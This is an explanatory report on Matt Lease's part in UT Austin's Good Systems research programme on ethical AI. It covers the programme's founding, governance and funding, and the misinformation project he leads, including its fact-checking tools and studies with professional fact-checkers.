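# Matt Lease's role in Good Systems, UT Austin's research programme on ethical AI

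## How Good Systems was founded and run, and Lease's place in it

Good Systems is a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) on how to design artificial intelligence that benefits society. It began in September 2019 and is due to end in 2027. UT Austin calls it a "grand challenge", its term for a multi-year programme in which many departments work on one social problem. Its members include computer scientists, engineers and people from journalism, English, architecture and public affairs. Matthew (Matt) Lease, a professor in the School of Information, helped to found Good Systems, sits on the faculty group that governs it, and leads one of its six long-running projects, on AI and misinformation.

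Lease is a computer scientist by training, with a doctorate from Brown University. His fields are crowdsourcing (splitting work such as data labelling among many people, usually online), information retrieval (the science behind search engines) and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to his official UT Austin biography, *Matthew Lease*, he also directs a laboratory on AI and human-centred computing, is an Amazon Scholar, and co-directs CosmicAI, a $20 million institute for AI in astronomy backed by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation. The biography calls him "a faculty founder and leader" of Good Systems, which is true but imprecise. The university's records show his role more exactly.

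### From Bridging Barriers to the launch

Good Systems came out of Bridging Barriers, an initiative that UT Austin's Office of the Vice President for Research started in 2016. Daniel Jaffe, the vice president at the time, explained that the initiative was needed because universities had done well out of specialisation for 500 years but were much less successful with problems that touch many disciplines (UT Austin, 2017).

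In September 2016 the university invited researchers from every discipline to submit concept papers, rather than fixing the topics in advance. Organisers sorted the ideas into themes and working groups, the groups held many meetings to merge them, and teams then submitted full research plans (UT Austin, 2021). Three grand challenges came out of this process: Planet Texas 2050, on making the state resilient; Whole Communities–Whole Health, on changing how science helps communities; and Good Systems.

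In UT Austin's *Changing of the Good Systems Chairs* (2022), Samuel Baker, a scholar of English literature, said that the early meetings began for him in January 2017, under the working title "Living the Good Life in a Tech-Driven World". One of his first jobs was to explain that this meant the examined life of the Greek philosophers, not a life of luxury. In UT Austin's *'We Chose the Right Problem'* (2026), Kenneth Fleischmann, a School of Information professor who studies the ethics of AI, dates the start of planning to 2016.

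Lease's part in these years is less clear. In July 2019, two months before the launch, he and Fleischmann were both serving on the Bridging Barriers Organizing Committee, according to UT Austin's *Good Systems Grand Challenge Initiative Funds Seven iSchool Professors, Four Projects* (2019), which gives no starting date for either. Neither Baker's recollections nor Fleischmann's mention Lease's work in the planning, but both name few colleagues, so the omission is weak evidence about his role. Lease can safely be called a founder in the sense that he helped to organise the programme before it opened and joined its first governing team, but the evidence doesn't support crediting him with the idea.

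The July announcement also covered the first seed grants, small one-year awards meant to get mixed teams started and help them win outside money later. Lease was on two of the winning teams. One, with the information scholar Amelia Acker and the engineer Joydeep Ghosh, planned to have a wide range of people help find bias in datasets. The other, with the information scientist Jacek Gwizdka, planned to design a search engine that helps people judge what they read. The student newspaper, The Daily Texan (2019), reported that Good Systems funded ten such projects in its first year at $100,000 each. Two of the ten was a good share, but Fleischmann and the journalism professor Sharon Strover each had two as well.

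The university's president, Gregory Fenves, announced Good Systems in a speech on 18 September 2019. Jaffe launched it by campus-wide email on 20 September, the date in UT Austin's *Good Systems Grand Challenge Launched* (2019).

### What makes a system "good"

Fleischmann gave the first definition of good systems in the programme's founding essay, UT Austin's *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society* (2019), calling them "human-AI partnerships that address society's needs and values". He argued that engineers usually judge solutions by their accuracy, precision or efficiency, but a system can have all of these and still do harm, much as an operation can succeed although the patient dies. Designers therefore have to consider intentions and effects as well as performance. Fleischmann did not think this would be easy, because people weigh privacy against security differently, for example,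 and philosophers still disagree about what makes even a person good.

Later versions named the values. UT Austin's *Good Systems Annual Report 2020* listed transparency, agency, trust, equality and justice. The current wording, in UT Austin's *Good Systems Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*, omits equality and justice and defines a good system as a human-AI partnership that strengthens people's agency, fosters trust and transparency, and supports an open and participatory society.

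None of the three definitions includes a test for whether a system is good. They do not specify how much transparency is enough, or what should happen when two of the values conflict. Fleischmann had wanted the first four years to produce agreed ways of evaluating systems as well as a definition. Without a shared test in the definition, individual projects have to make much of that judgement themselves, deciding what "good" means for a street camera or a power drill.

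### The executive team and its chairs

A faculty committee called the executive team governs Good Systems. Its eight founding members were Baker, Fleischmann, Lease, Strover, the transport engineer Chandra Bhat, the English professor Tanya Clement, the urban planner Junfeng Jiao and the computer scientist Peter Stone. UT Austin's *Good Systems Annual Report 2021* lists Clement on the team from 2018 to 2021, which suggests that the group existed about a year before the launch. The public affairs professor Sherri Greenberg and the robotics engineer Luis Sentis joined during the programme's third year.

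The chair changes each September:

| Academic year | Chair | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Kenneth Fleischmann | Information |
| 2020–21 | Junfeng Jiao | Architecture |
| 2021–22 | Samuel Baker | English |
| 2022–23 | Sharon Strover | Journalism and media |
| 2023–24 | Sherri Greenberg | Public affairs |
| 2024–25 | Luis Sentis | Aerospace engineering |
| 2025–26 | Kenneth Fleischmann | Information |
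| 2026–27 | Chandra Bhat | Civil engineering |

Lease has never held the post. Of the eight founding members, five have chaired the team and three (Clement, Stone and Lease) have not.

The team meets monthly. According to Strover's account of her year as chair, in UT Austin's *Changing of the Good Systems Chairs* (2023), members spent the first six months of meetings presenting their latest research to one another. For many of the projects, this was the first report the team had heard directly from the lead researchers. The programme was by then three years old and its main projects a year old, and so late a first report suggests fairly light central control. Permanent staff in the vice president's office do much of the work of coordinating the programme.

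Lease is on the leadership lists for 2020, 2021 and 2025. UT Austin's *For Media*, a directory of experts that already shows Bhat as chair, still lists him on the executive team. He is a leader in the sense that he has long served on the governing committee and runs one of the six main projects. Other people ran the programme as a whole and did much of its outside policy work, although Greenberg mentioned Lease's expert testimony to a Texas House committee when she looked back on her year as chair (UT Austin, 2024).

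### From seed grants to six core projects

For its first two years Good Systems mainly gave small grants. A second round in September 2020 added 11 projects, seven of them joint work with the City of Austin. Fleischmann explained in UT Austin's *Good Systems Enters Second Year* (2020) that the programme had also drawn up eight research focus areas that summer. It had appointed directors to build a community of researchers around each. Two of the areas, disinformation and transparent AI, were in Lease's field. Josephine Lukito and Samuel Woolley of the journalism school directed the disinformation area, and Ghosh directed transparent AI.

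Building on the focus areas, Good Systems launched six core projects in September 2021, each planned to last six years. These have been the centre of the programme since. Lease leads the one on information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of the information people receive.

The other five vary widely. *Being Watched: Embedding Ethics in Public Cameras*, led by Strover, studies how cities use AI-equipped cameras and who should be able to see the footage. *Making Smart Tools Work for Everyone*, also called *Smart Hand Tools* and led by Fleischmann, develops sensors for drills and saws with the tradespeople who use them. Jiao's *A Good System for Smart Cities* builds planning software, including a 3D model of Austin that takes in live traffic data. *Living and Working with Robots*, which Baker has co-led since 2022, studies how people and robots share a space. In one study, its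 researchers measured signs of stress in people who met four-legged robots indoors. The last project, led by the media scholar S. Craig Watkins, deals with fairness in transport, health and public administration. It was called *Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity* in the 2025 report and is now *Designing AI for Social Fairness*.

In 2023 Good Systems tried to connect its six separate projects through three shared themes, set out in UT Austin's *Good Systems*: how to keep AI safe and in line with human values, how generative AI affects knowledge and power, and how jobs change when people work alongside AI. Each theme had a lead researcher. One of them, Jared Jensen of the journalism school, interviewed Good Systems' own researchers about how they negotiate ethical questions in mixed teams.

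The City of Austin has been the closest outside partner. The collaboration began in February 2020, and the joint projects helped bring about a $7.5 million master agreement that makes it easier for the city and the university to work together. In one joint project, mathematicians and engineers worked with the local ambulance service on a dispatch algorithm that could cut response times by 88 seconds. Fleischmann said in 2026 that most of the core projects still worked with the city. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, gave $1 million in 2022 to add staff and students across all six areas, according to UT Austin's *New Partnership Will Scale Up Investment in Ethical AI Research and Innovation* (2022).

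### Size, and the "$20M"

In its report for fiscal year 2025, UT Austin counted 147 active researchers, 75 student researchers and 47 scholarly works from the past year. In 2020, Fleischmann had put the network at more than 160 researchers. The two counts may have been made differently, but they give no sign that the programme has grown much since its first year.

The running total of Good Systems' external funding rose from $1.9 million in 2020 to $7.5 million in 2021 and more than $21 million in 2025. Researchers in the programme won this money from government agencies, companies and foundations for work that fits its aims. The seven awards for fiscal year 2025 total about $2.6 million. More than half of that is a single National Institutes of Health grant to Jessy Li, a linguist on Lease's project team, for making automatic simplification of medical documents safer. Lease is not listed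 as a recipient of any of the seven.

Lease's biography describes Good Systems as an "eight-year, $20M" grand challenge. It is tempting to match this with the $21 million, but the two are probably not the same thing. The biography's figure reads like the cost of the whole programme over its whole life. The $21 million is what researchers had raised from outside by 2025, and it leaves out the university's own spending, such as the $1 million or so in first-year seed grants. There is even a third figure of similar size: in 2020 and 2021 the university cited more than $22.5 million in other externally funded projects to which Good Systems had only lent expertise. Since the biography offers no breakdown, the $20 million is best taken as a round number for the programme. It is certainly not a measure of money that Lease controls. (CosmicAI, which Lease does co-direct, happens to carry the same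 price tag.)

### The final year

Bhat took over from Fleischmann in September 2026 for what both describe, in UT Austin's *Changing of the Chairs* (2026), as the last year of the grand challenge. The programme has stayed active late in its life. Under Fleischmann it ran a new call for seed proposals, received 48, and funded six teams with a total of 24 researchers. In September 2026 UT Austin also announced a $30 million NSF centre that grew out of the robots project. The centre studies how people and robots adapt to each other and has researchers from six universities. Its award is larger than all the external funding Good Systems had counted up to 2025.

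The future of the rest is less clear. Sentis was already writing about a roadmap for the years after 2027 in 2024, and Fleischmann now talks of a "Good Systems 2.0". In his August 2026 interview, Fleischmann was confident that the work would go on, but he left the form of the new programme open and gave no budget or starting date. Lease lists his time on the leadership team as 2019 to 2027 on his web page, *Matthew Lease*.

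## The project on misinformation that Lease leads

The core project that Lease leads builds AI tools for journalists, professional fact-checkers and information analysts. It followed two smaller grants, changed its title partway through, and had ten faculty members from six departments by 2025. Its best-known tools came from Lease's teammates rather than from Lease.

### From a seed grant to a six-year project

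Lease was already working on misinformation in his 2019 seed project with Gwizdka and Talia Stroud, a communication researcher. UT Austin described the project's aim as designing partnerships between people and AI to curb the spread of misinformation online. Lease's other seed project, on bias in datasets, addressed fairness, which later became part of the core project's mission.

Lease and Fleischmann also won $150,000 from the Micron Foundation, the charity of the chipmaker Micron Technology, for a two-year project on misinformation and socially responsible AI. Stroud, Baker and Strover made up the rest of the team. Other researchers were then building systems to predict whether a news story was real or fake. According to the UT Austin School of Information, the team asked why anyone should trust "a black-box AI model telling them what to believe" when many people distrust even well-known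 news outlets and fact-checkers. (A black-box model gives an answer without showing how it got there.) They wanted systems that would help people decide for themselves, and Lease promised interface designs, prototypes and tests with users.

The core project began in September 2021 with a largely new group. None of Lease's four partners on the Micron grant appears on the core project's team lists, and three of them, Fleischmann, Baker and Strover, work on other core projects. The Micron team wanted to help ordinary people decide what to believe, whereas Lease's core project mainly serves professionals.

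### The change of title and the mission

The project was first called *Designing Responsible AI Technologies to Curb Disinformation*. Good Systems still used that title in its *Fiscal Years 2022 and 2023 Biennial Report*, which already names Greenberg as chair for 2023–24. The page for Good Systems' *Disinformation Day 2024*, held on 2 May 2024, has the new ending, *to Protect Information Integrity*, at the top but still has the old title at the bottom. The title therefore probably changed between the autumn of 2023 and May 2024. Good Systems gave no reason for the change in its reports or on the event page.

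The new title fits the mission better than the old one did. Disinformation is only the deliberate kind of falsehood. In Good Systems' *Designing Responsible AI Technologies to Protect Information Integrity*, the mission also takes in honest mistakes, and the conflicting reports that decision-makers face during a disaster or a pandemic. (In another version of the page, Good Systems avoids both technical terms and writes of "incorrect and misleading information".)

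The mission is for tools to be fair, so that they protect groups who might otherwise bear more than their share of the harm, and explainable, so that people can combine the speed and scale of AI with their own knowledge and judgement. The aim of explainability continues the Micron team's concern about black boxes.

### Who is on the team

In Good Systems' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*, the team has ten members:

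| Member | Department | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Lease (lead) | Information | Explainable AI and tools for fact-checkers |
| Dhiraj Murthy (co-lead) | Journalism and media | Bots, fringe platforms and health misinformation |
| Josephine Lukito | Journalism and media | Elections and state-sponsored disinformation |
| Greg Durrett | Computer science | Automated checking of text |
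| Jessy Li | Linguistics | Language analysis and explainable models |
| Maria De-Arteaga | Business | Fairness in machine learning |
| Maytal Saar-Tsechansky | Business | Correcting bias in the labels used to train AI |
| Min Kyung Lee | Information | How people respond to misinformation labels |
| Jacek Gwizdka | Information | Search and the ranking of claims to check |
| Ashwin Rajadesingan | Communication studies | Constructive disagreement online |

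The 2022–23 list had eight names. It included David Beaver, a linguist and philosopher who is no longer listed, but not Gwizdka, Rajadesingan or Saar-Tsechansky. De-Arteaga told Good Systems that a business school belongs in such a project because its researchers study how technologies affect organisations and society, and design new ones with those effects in mind.

Both reports name Lease as project lead and Murthy as co-lead, but Good Systems has also described them both as co-leads. At the project's main public event, Murthy was at least as prominent as Lease.

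### Disinformation Day

The team held its first Disinformation Day online on 26 October 2022. About 150 people attended, according to Good Systems' *Disinformation Day 2022 Considers Pressing Need for Cross-sector Collaboration* (2022). According to the schedule in Good Systems' *Disinformation Day* (2022), Murthy opened and closed the event, and Lease introduced the Good Systems programme and chaired the questions after the keynote. Good Systems' account of the day quotes Murthy, who named fact-checking and fairness in the labelled data that AI systems learn from as its two themes, but it reports nothing Lease said about the project's aims.

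David Corney, a data scientist at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, gave the keynote. He thought that fact-checkers, who face far more claims than they can check, should ask each day which one matters most. Durrett then told a panel of toolmakers that language technology had advanced quickly, but not necessarily in the direction fact-checkers needed. The panellists wanted more languages, up-to-date data, and better ways to handle images and video. On a second panel, Sukrit Venkatagiri of the University of Washington argued that researchers should ask who is worst affected by misinformation as well as how many people it reaches.

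Lukito closed with a list of needs, including resources in languages other than English, checking of video and other media, detection across several platforms, and work that doesn't "sit in academic papers". The list is a useful standard for judging what the team has built since.

Durrett and Li organised the 2024 edition, at which Lease was not a listed speaker. Beaver, a former member of the project, and the philosopher Jason Stanley challenged the project's premise unusually directly there. They pointed out that biased messages need not contain any false facts, and asked whether the problem lies in individual messages or in the well-being of social groups. If they are right, even a perfect fact-checking machine would miss much propaganda. The communication scholar Alice Marwick added that half a century of research shows that immediate exposure to media rarely changes people's beliefs.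 Both arguments give reason to doubt that better fact-checking alone would fix political division, though it remains useful because journalists still need to know whether a claim is true.

### MiniCheck

Durrett's best-known contribution deals with false statements made by AI. A language model may get a fact wrong even when given the right document. MiniCheck, which Durrett built with co-authors Tang and Laban, compares each sentence from a model with one or more source documents and decides whether any of them supports it.

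This is harder than matching words. According to an AI summary used as an example in *MiniCheck* (2024), experts disagree with airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. A checker has to separate the facts in a sentence, and may need to combine several lines of the source to test each one.

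Tang, Laban and Durrett had too few real examples of such errors to train on, so they used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to generate more. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and worked them into a document. It then rewrote the document without one of the sentences, so that it no longer supported the claim. A second method started with real documents and removed sentences one at a time. The team trained a small model on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset.

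They tested it on ten datasets labelled by people and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and the best earlier specialised checker 70.4%. Running the whole test of about 13,000 items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Good Systems describes this as "the power of ChatGPT-4 at a fraction of the cost", which is true only for this one task. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4 since 2024, so matching it no longer means being close to the best. The company Bespoke Labs has since extended MiniCheck and made it a commercial product. Durrett also worked with the company on Bespoke-MiniChart, a model that answers questions about charts.

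On Lukito's list, MiniCheck does well at moving beyond the academic paper but less well on language, because its developers trained it only on English. It also falls short of the project's mission by giving a verdict without reasons, so a user cannot easily see which part of a sentence is unsupported. MiniCheck tests only whether a document supports a statement, so a false statement can still pass if the document is wrong.

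### Entendre and the mpox dashboard

Murthy studies how false information spreads. With four colleagues, Murthy co-wrote *Entendre, a Social Bot Detection Tool* (Venkatesh, Vinton and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for finding bots, or automated accounts, on small platforms with little moderation. Most bot detectors were made for Twitter. Entendre instead uses features that nearly all social networks share, such as posts, approvals and profile text, so researchers can adapt it to a new platform. The authors accepted some loss of accuracy in return.

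The full version uses a random forest, a method in which many simple decision trees each vote on whether an account is a bot. It was trained on 50,000 labelled posts from Parler, a right-wing social network. It gives the likelihood that an account is a bot as a percentage, along with charts of the account's activity.

But the paper's main finding came from an earlier prototype, which the team built before it had labelled data and which used simple rules. The prototype looked for near-identical posts, more than 100 posts a day, and a suspiciously even balance between followers and accounts followed. It flagged 1,916 of 38,379 users (4.99%) in a sample that the team built up from racist posts on Parler.

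That figure is weak evidence about how many bots Parler had. The sample did not represent the whole network, and a very active person could break the rules. Venkatesh and colleagues also published no accuracy figure for either version. The general approach has better support. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a random forest using only accounts' behaviour scored 0.977 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One using only the content of posts scored 0.830, and combining the two scored only 0.981. This suggests that Entendre's designers were right to look beyond what accounts write, though it doesn't show that Entendre works.

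Murthy also developed a dashboard that displays news and social media information about mpox, the disease formerly called monkeypox. The City of Austin's needs shaped its design. Murthy had earlier built PoxVerifi, a 2022 system for checking claims about the disease, with Akaash Kolluri and Kami Vinton, who both later worked on Entendre. Good Systems did not report how many people used the dashboard or whether it changed any decisions, so its value is hard to judge.

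### Lukito's research on elections

Lukito studies the campaigns themselves. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report cited her research on Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Good Systems' *Elections in the Age of AI* (2024). She and ten co-authors later studied how candidates in the 2022 midterm elections used several social media platforms. In 2025 the team was still analysing its data on the 2024 elections.

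A 2024 case shows why automatic detection is difficult. US prosecutors alleged that two Russians channelled almost $10 million to well-known conservative influencers through a company called Tenet Media. Lukito explained that the influencers thought the money was for ordinary paid promotion. They were real people with real audiences, so a bot detector would not have flagged them.

Lukito has also looked at what happens after someone believes a falsehood. She found that logical argument often fails in heated political conversations, and that language that builds a connection works better. She suggests asking "Where did you hear that?" instead of telling people they are wrong. Her findings are in slight tension with the project's focus on checking facts, and resemble the doubts that Beaver and Stanley raised. Lukito sees a use for both fact-checking and building a connection, and has worked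 on AI that sorts large amounts of content so that human fact-checkers can concentrate on the most important claims.

### How far the disciplines worked together

Authorship is a rough measure of how far the project brought different fields together, and its best-known outputs mostly came from separate groups. MiniCheck has only one author from the core team, Durrett. Entendre has five authors, all from the Computational Media Lab, although they come from computer science, journalism and film. Lukito's midterm study includes no other core team member.

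The collaboration is easier to see in less prominent papers, where Lease usually connects the collaborators. Three papers on the fiscal year 2025 publication list bring together core team members from different departments, and Lease is an author of all three. One, with De-Arteaga, examines the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in detecting toxic speech. Another, with Li, explains a model's predictions by pointing to the examples it learned from. The third, with Rajadesingan, is about rewording disagreement so that the other side is more willing to listen. Lease had earlier written with Murthy about building hate speech datasets, and Lease's studies with fact-checkers involved Lee and Gwizdka, both colleagues in the School of Information. The main exception is Li and Durrett, who have worked together without Lease and won an outstanding paper award in 2024.

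The outside awards that Good Systems lists in this area also went to individual members: $432,953 from Open Philanthropy to Durrett for work on generating long texts, $71,500 from Amazon to Lease for fairer detection of toxic language, and $68,000 from the Knight Foundation to Lukito for sharing sensitive data. Amazon was the main funder of MiniCheck, and Good Systems was one of several smaller funders.

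Author lists do not show every kind of help. Li commented on a draft of the MiniCheck paper, for example, and shared events may have influenced work credited to only one group. Still, the project looks more like a set of laboratories with some strong links than a single team building one system. The links matter for the mission because Lease's joint papers with De-Arteaga and Li deal directly with fairness and explanation, which MiniCheck and Entendre largely do not address.

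## Lease's studies with professional fact-checkers

Lease's own research for the core project is mostly about professional fact-checkers. Few people do this work. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, cite a census of 378 active fact-checking projects worldwide and note that some countries have only one fact-checker. Software could help, but much of what researchers have built is little used. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), an independent survey of the field, attributes this to designs that ignore how fact-checking works in practice and what the people involved need. Lease and his colleagues responded by bringing fact-checkers into the design work, first to say what they wanted and later to try a prototype.

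### The stages of a fact-check

A fact-checker chooses a claim, looks for evidence, reaches a verdict and publishes it. Researchers divide this process differently. The journalism scholar Lucas Graves adds contacting the person who made the claim and working with experts. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Report task 4.2 Fact checkers user needs* (2022) splits the search for evidence into writing questions and finding answers to them.

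Even a short claim can take a lot of work to check. If someone says that crime in "Midtown" rose 30% last quarter, they could mean Midtown Manhattan or one of several places in Florida. The fact-checker has to work out which, find the figures and decide whether they support the claim. Before any of that, someone has to decide whether the claim is worth the time, which fact-checkers call its checkworthiness.

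*Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) notes that AI researchers often reduce checkworthiness to a yes-or-no label, although priority is subjective. Fact-checkers in a Duke Reporters' Lab project used ClaimBuster, the first system for detecting checkworthy claims, according to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021).

### Earlier work, 2018 to 2023

Lease was studying fact-checking before Good Systems began. In 2018 he and several colleagues built a "mixed-initiative" interface, in which the software and the user share the work. The software found articles about a claim and predicted whether the claim was true, and users could correct some of its assumptions, such as how much to trust a source. People judged claims better when the prediction was right but often did worse when it was wrong, though being able to adjust the system helped them recover.

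ProtoTEx, a 2022 model that Lease developed with Li and others, classifies text (as propaganda, for instance) by comparing it with groups of training examples. It can explain its decisions by showing users similar examples.

In 2023 Das, Liu, Lease and a fourth colleague reviewed the field in *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* and argued for AI that strengthens human fact-checkers instead of replacing them. *Co-FactChecker* (2026), which presents a framework for people and AI reasoning models to verify claims together, cites the survey.

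### Designing tools with 22 fact-checkers

In *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking* (2023), Liu, Das and colleagues asked 22 professional fact-checkers from nine countries what they would want AI to do. Eight worked in the United States, four in South Africa and three in Nepal. The researchers used co-design, in which a tool's intended users help to design it, and called their procedure "Matchmaking for AI". Most fact-checkers know little about how AI works, so the team first taught the participants enough to make realistic suggestions.

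In the first session, which lasted 90 minutes, each fact-checker brought four claims from past work, including one that was hard to check and one with a surprising verdict. The fact-checker talked through a typical investigation while a designer mapped its steps, tools and problems.

The second session lasted two hours, and 20 of the 22 participants took part. A language-technology researcher joined, and participants tried eight rough demonstrations, including one that picked out checkable sentences and another that gave an automatic verdict. Some ran on working models. For others, the team prepared a mixture of right and wrong outputs in advance. Participants then sketched their own tools, specifying the inputs, outputs and data each would need.

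The sessions produced 11 ideas:

| Stage | What the fact-checkers proposed |
|---|---|
| Before claims appear | Forecast likely falsehoods ahead of events such as elections |
| Monitoring | Link claims to wider narratives; track the credibility of social media users |
| Choosing | Add context to vague claims; filter claims by personal criteria; warn fact-checkers of bias in their own choices |
| Investigating | Draft short briefs for editors; find the right official database for a statistic |
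| Writing | Analyse how readers respond; draft routine parts of a report; criticise a finished draft |

Most of these ideas would help fact-checkers reach a verdict but leave the decision to a person. One participant, for example, wanted a tool to trace a statistic to its source but still expected fact-checkers to confirm the source themselves. Participants also saw problems with some of the ideas. One argued that a bias warning might push fact-checkers towards an artificial balance if all the false claims were coming from one party.

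Several participants were wary of AI at first and became more open to it after trying the demonstrations. That is encouraging for the method but weak evidence that the tools help, since the participants had just spent hours with researchers who openly believed the technology could be useful.

Each session had time to develop only about two ideas, and the team didn't ask the fact-checkers to rank the final list, so the study doesn't show which of the 11 ideas they want most. The team also steered them towards tools for text, and the list largely omits images and video, which speakers at the first Disinformation Day had named as a pressing need. The team had not yet built or tested any of the designs.

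The published version (2024) won an honourable mention at CSCW, a conference on how people use computers to work together. It lists Liu, Das and Alexander Boltz as equal first authors, with Lease and Lee last. Houjiang Liu's project page, *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, lists Lease, Lee and Gwizdka as instructors, and Good Systems as a funder alongside the NSF and the Knight Foundation. Lease's role was therefore probably closer to supervising the research than to running the sessions.

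### Which claims to check first

The idea of filtering claims by personal criteria led to a working prototype. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024) tested it with 14 full-time journalists and two researchers who used to be fact-checkers. The team wanted to address a complaint about the monitoring tool that Meta gave its fact-checking partners, which ranked claims using signals such as popularity and user reports. Fact-checkers couldn't see how the tool combined these signals and found the ranking hard to trust.

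The new prototype scored each claim on four dimensions: whether it was verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful, and of interest to the public. For each dimension, a simple model estimated the probability that the claim qualified. Fact-checkers then moved a slider between 0 and 1 to set how much that dimension should count. The prototype multiplied each probability (P) by its slider weight (W), squared the result and added everything up:

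score = (W₁P₁)² + (W₂P₂)² + (W₃P₃)² + (W₄P₄)²

In an invented example with invented scores, a post claims that a small-town clinic is giving children expired vaccines. It gets 0.9 for verifiable, 0.5 for likely false, 0.9 for likely harmful and 0.2 for public interest, because few people outside the town have noticed. A tool with a single checkworthiness score gives it 0.5 and ranks it below another post that scores 0.6 on everything.

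If a fact-checker cares only about verifiability and harm, she sets those two sliders to 1 and the others to 0. The clinic claim then scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and the rival claim 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so the clinic claim moves ahead. If a colleague counts only public interest, the clinic claim scores 0.04 and the rival claim 0.36, so the rival claim ranks first again.

The squaring is meant to make the ranking respond more sharply to the sliders, but it doesn't do so for every claim. A slider has a stronger effect than it would in a plain weighted sum only when its weight exceeds 1/(2P), where P is the claim's probability. For a claim with a probability of 0.9, that threshold is about 0.56. For a claim at 0.5 or below, the weight can never exceed the threshold, so fact-checkers have less control over the claims that a model may have underrated. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

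Participants could also describe a new criterion in plain English, which GPT-3.5, an already dated OpenAI model, turned into another slider. One participant used this to find claims about the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Another asked for claims likely to spread because they cause fear and panic.

### What the fact-checkers did with it

Each participant used both the four-slider prototype and a version with one general "checkworthy" slider, in random order and with different claims. They first collected as many interesting claims as they could, then chose the three most worth checking.

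When asked beforehand, the fact-checkers rated all four dimensions as almost equally important, with averages between 4.44 and 4.81 out of 5. In practice, they gave verifiability an average weight of 0.77 and public interest only 0.39. The paper reports the differences in weights as statistically significant, but its test statistic (6.156) is below the roughly 7.8 normally needed when comparing four dimensions. With so few participants, the gap is better treated as a strong hint.

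The main finding is that many fact-checkers work through the dimensions in order. They start with a condition that a claim must meet, then weigh factors that depend on the context, and consider the rest only if they have reason to. Eight participants showed all three levels, six showed a simpler version and two showed no hierarchy. Earlier interview studies had found no systematic approach.

The fact-checkers also disagreed about what to prioritise. Six put verifiability first, which one called "non-negotiable". Three participants from India put harm first. One explained that fact-checkers there may answer a dangerous opinion with other opinions, even when it contains no fact to check. Priorities also change with the news. A participant in Britain had put harm first at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, but gave more weight to topic and public interest when covering Israel and Gaza. The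 best argument for the sliders is that a single fixed score can't serve all of these people.

It is less clear whether the sliders led to better choices. Participants rated the four-slider version higher for searching a specific topic (4.56 against 3.44 out of 5) and for investigating several criteria at once (4.62 against 3.38). Their satisfaction with the claims they found rose only from 3.75 to 4.19, which could easily be chance. Before adding any filters of their own, the group found 63 different claims with the single slider and 43 with the four. The four-slider version produced more of the claims in the final selection (23 against 19), but the participants themselves decided which claims were best, so there was no independent measure of quality. The custom filters greatly reduced the number of searches in the four-slider version without clearly improving the choices, and several people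 found the instructions hard to write.

The test also differed from fact-checkers' real work. It used about 500 old tweets about COVID-19, and the models behind the sliders were right only 70–75% of the time. The prototype left out urgency and how fast a claim was spreading, although fact-checkers care about both.

In the acknowledgements, Liu and colleagues thank Good Systems, the Knight Foundation and the Micron Foundation for their support.

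### Does a person need to stay in the loop?

Lease's studies are based on the assumption that people should make the important decisions and AI should support them, a design known as human-in-the-loop. The fact-checkers agreed, but they had a personal interest in whether a machine should do their jobs.

Independent research in Europe found similar views. Hrckova and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, then surveyed 24 people from 20 European countries, whose organisations made up about 62% of the active European members of the International Fact-Checking Network. The study describes scepticism about automating the whole process and proposes "autonomation", a term from Toyota's factories. Machines would take over the routine tasks, and people could correct the machines' mistakes without watching them constantly. The researchers also argue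 that AI researchers have neglected monitoring online spaces, which some earlier studies call the hardest part of the job. Lease's participants had also asked for help with monitoring.

The interviews took place between December 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Current models are far stronger than any in these studies, so any argument that AI is too inaccurate to do the work has to be tested again on them. The argument from values is less affected. A better model could estimate more accurately how much harm a claim will do, but each news organisation would still have to decide whether harm should come before verifiability.

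Human review does not guarantee accuracy either. In Lease's 2018 experiment, people followed the software even when it was wrong, so a person who simply approves an AI's verdict may add very little.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology pose a more direct challenge. They tested AI-written "pre-bunking" articles, which give people accurate information about a false claim before they encounter it. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that the experiment assigned 4,293 registered US voters to one of five election rumours. Participants read either a pre-bunking article or a neutral one, then a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who read the neutral article, but fell slightly among those who read the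 pre-bunking article.

A week later the effect was smaller. The preprint, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), adds that only the effect on belief in the rumours lasted. The articles had also raised confidence in national elections, but that gain did not last.

Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked just as well without further human review as with it. This is the most important result for Lease's approach, and good evidence that a person doesn't always have to edit every piece of text. But the experiment measured whether the articles changed beliefs, and a persuasive article can still contain a mistake. The rumours were also familiar, about topics such as voting machines and voter rolls. When a claim is new, a fact-checker often has to find out what is true before anyone, human or AI, can write the response.

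The two lines of research are related. One of the 11 ideas from Lease's co-design sessions was to forecast falsehoods and answer them early, and one participant wanted coverage ready three months in advance. AI could draft that coverage while people choose the claims and establish the facts.

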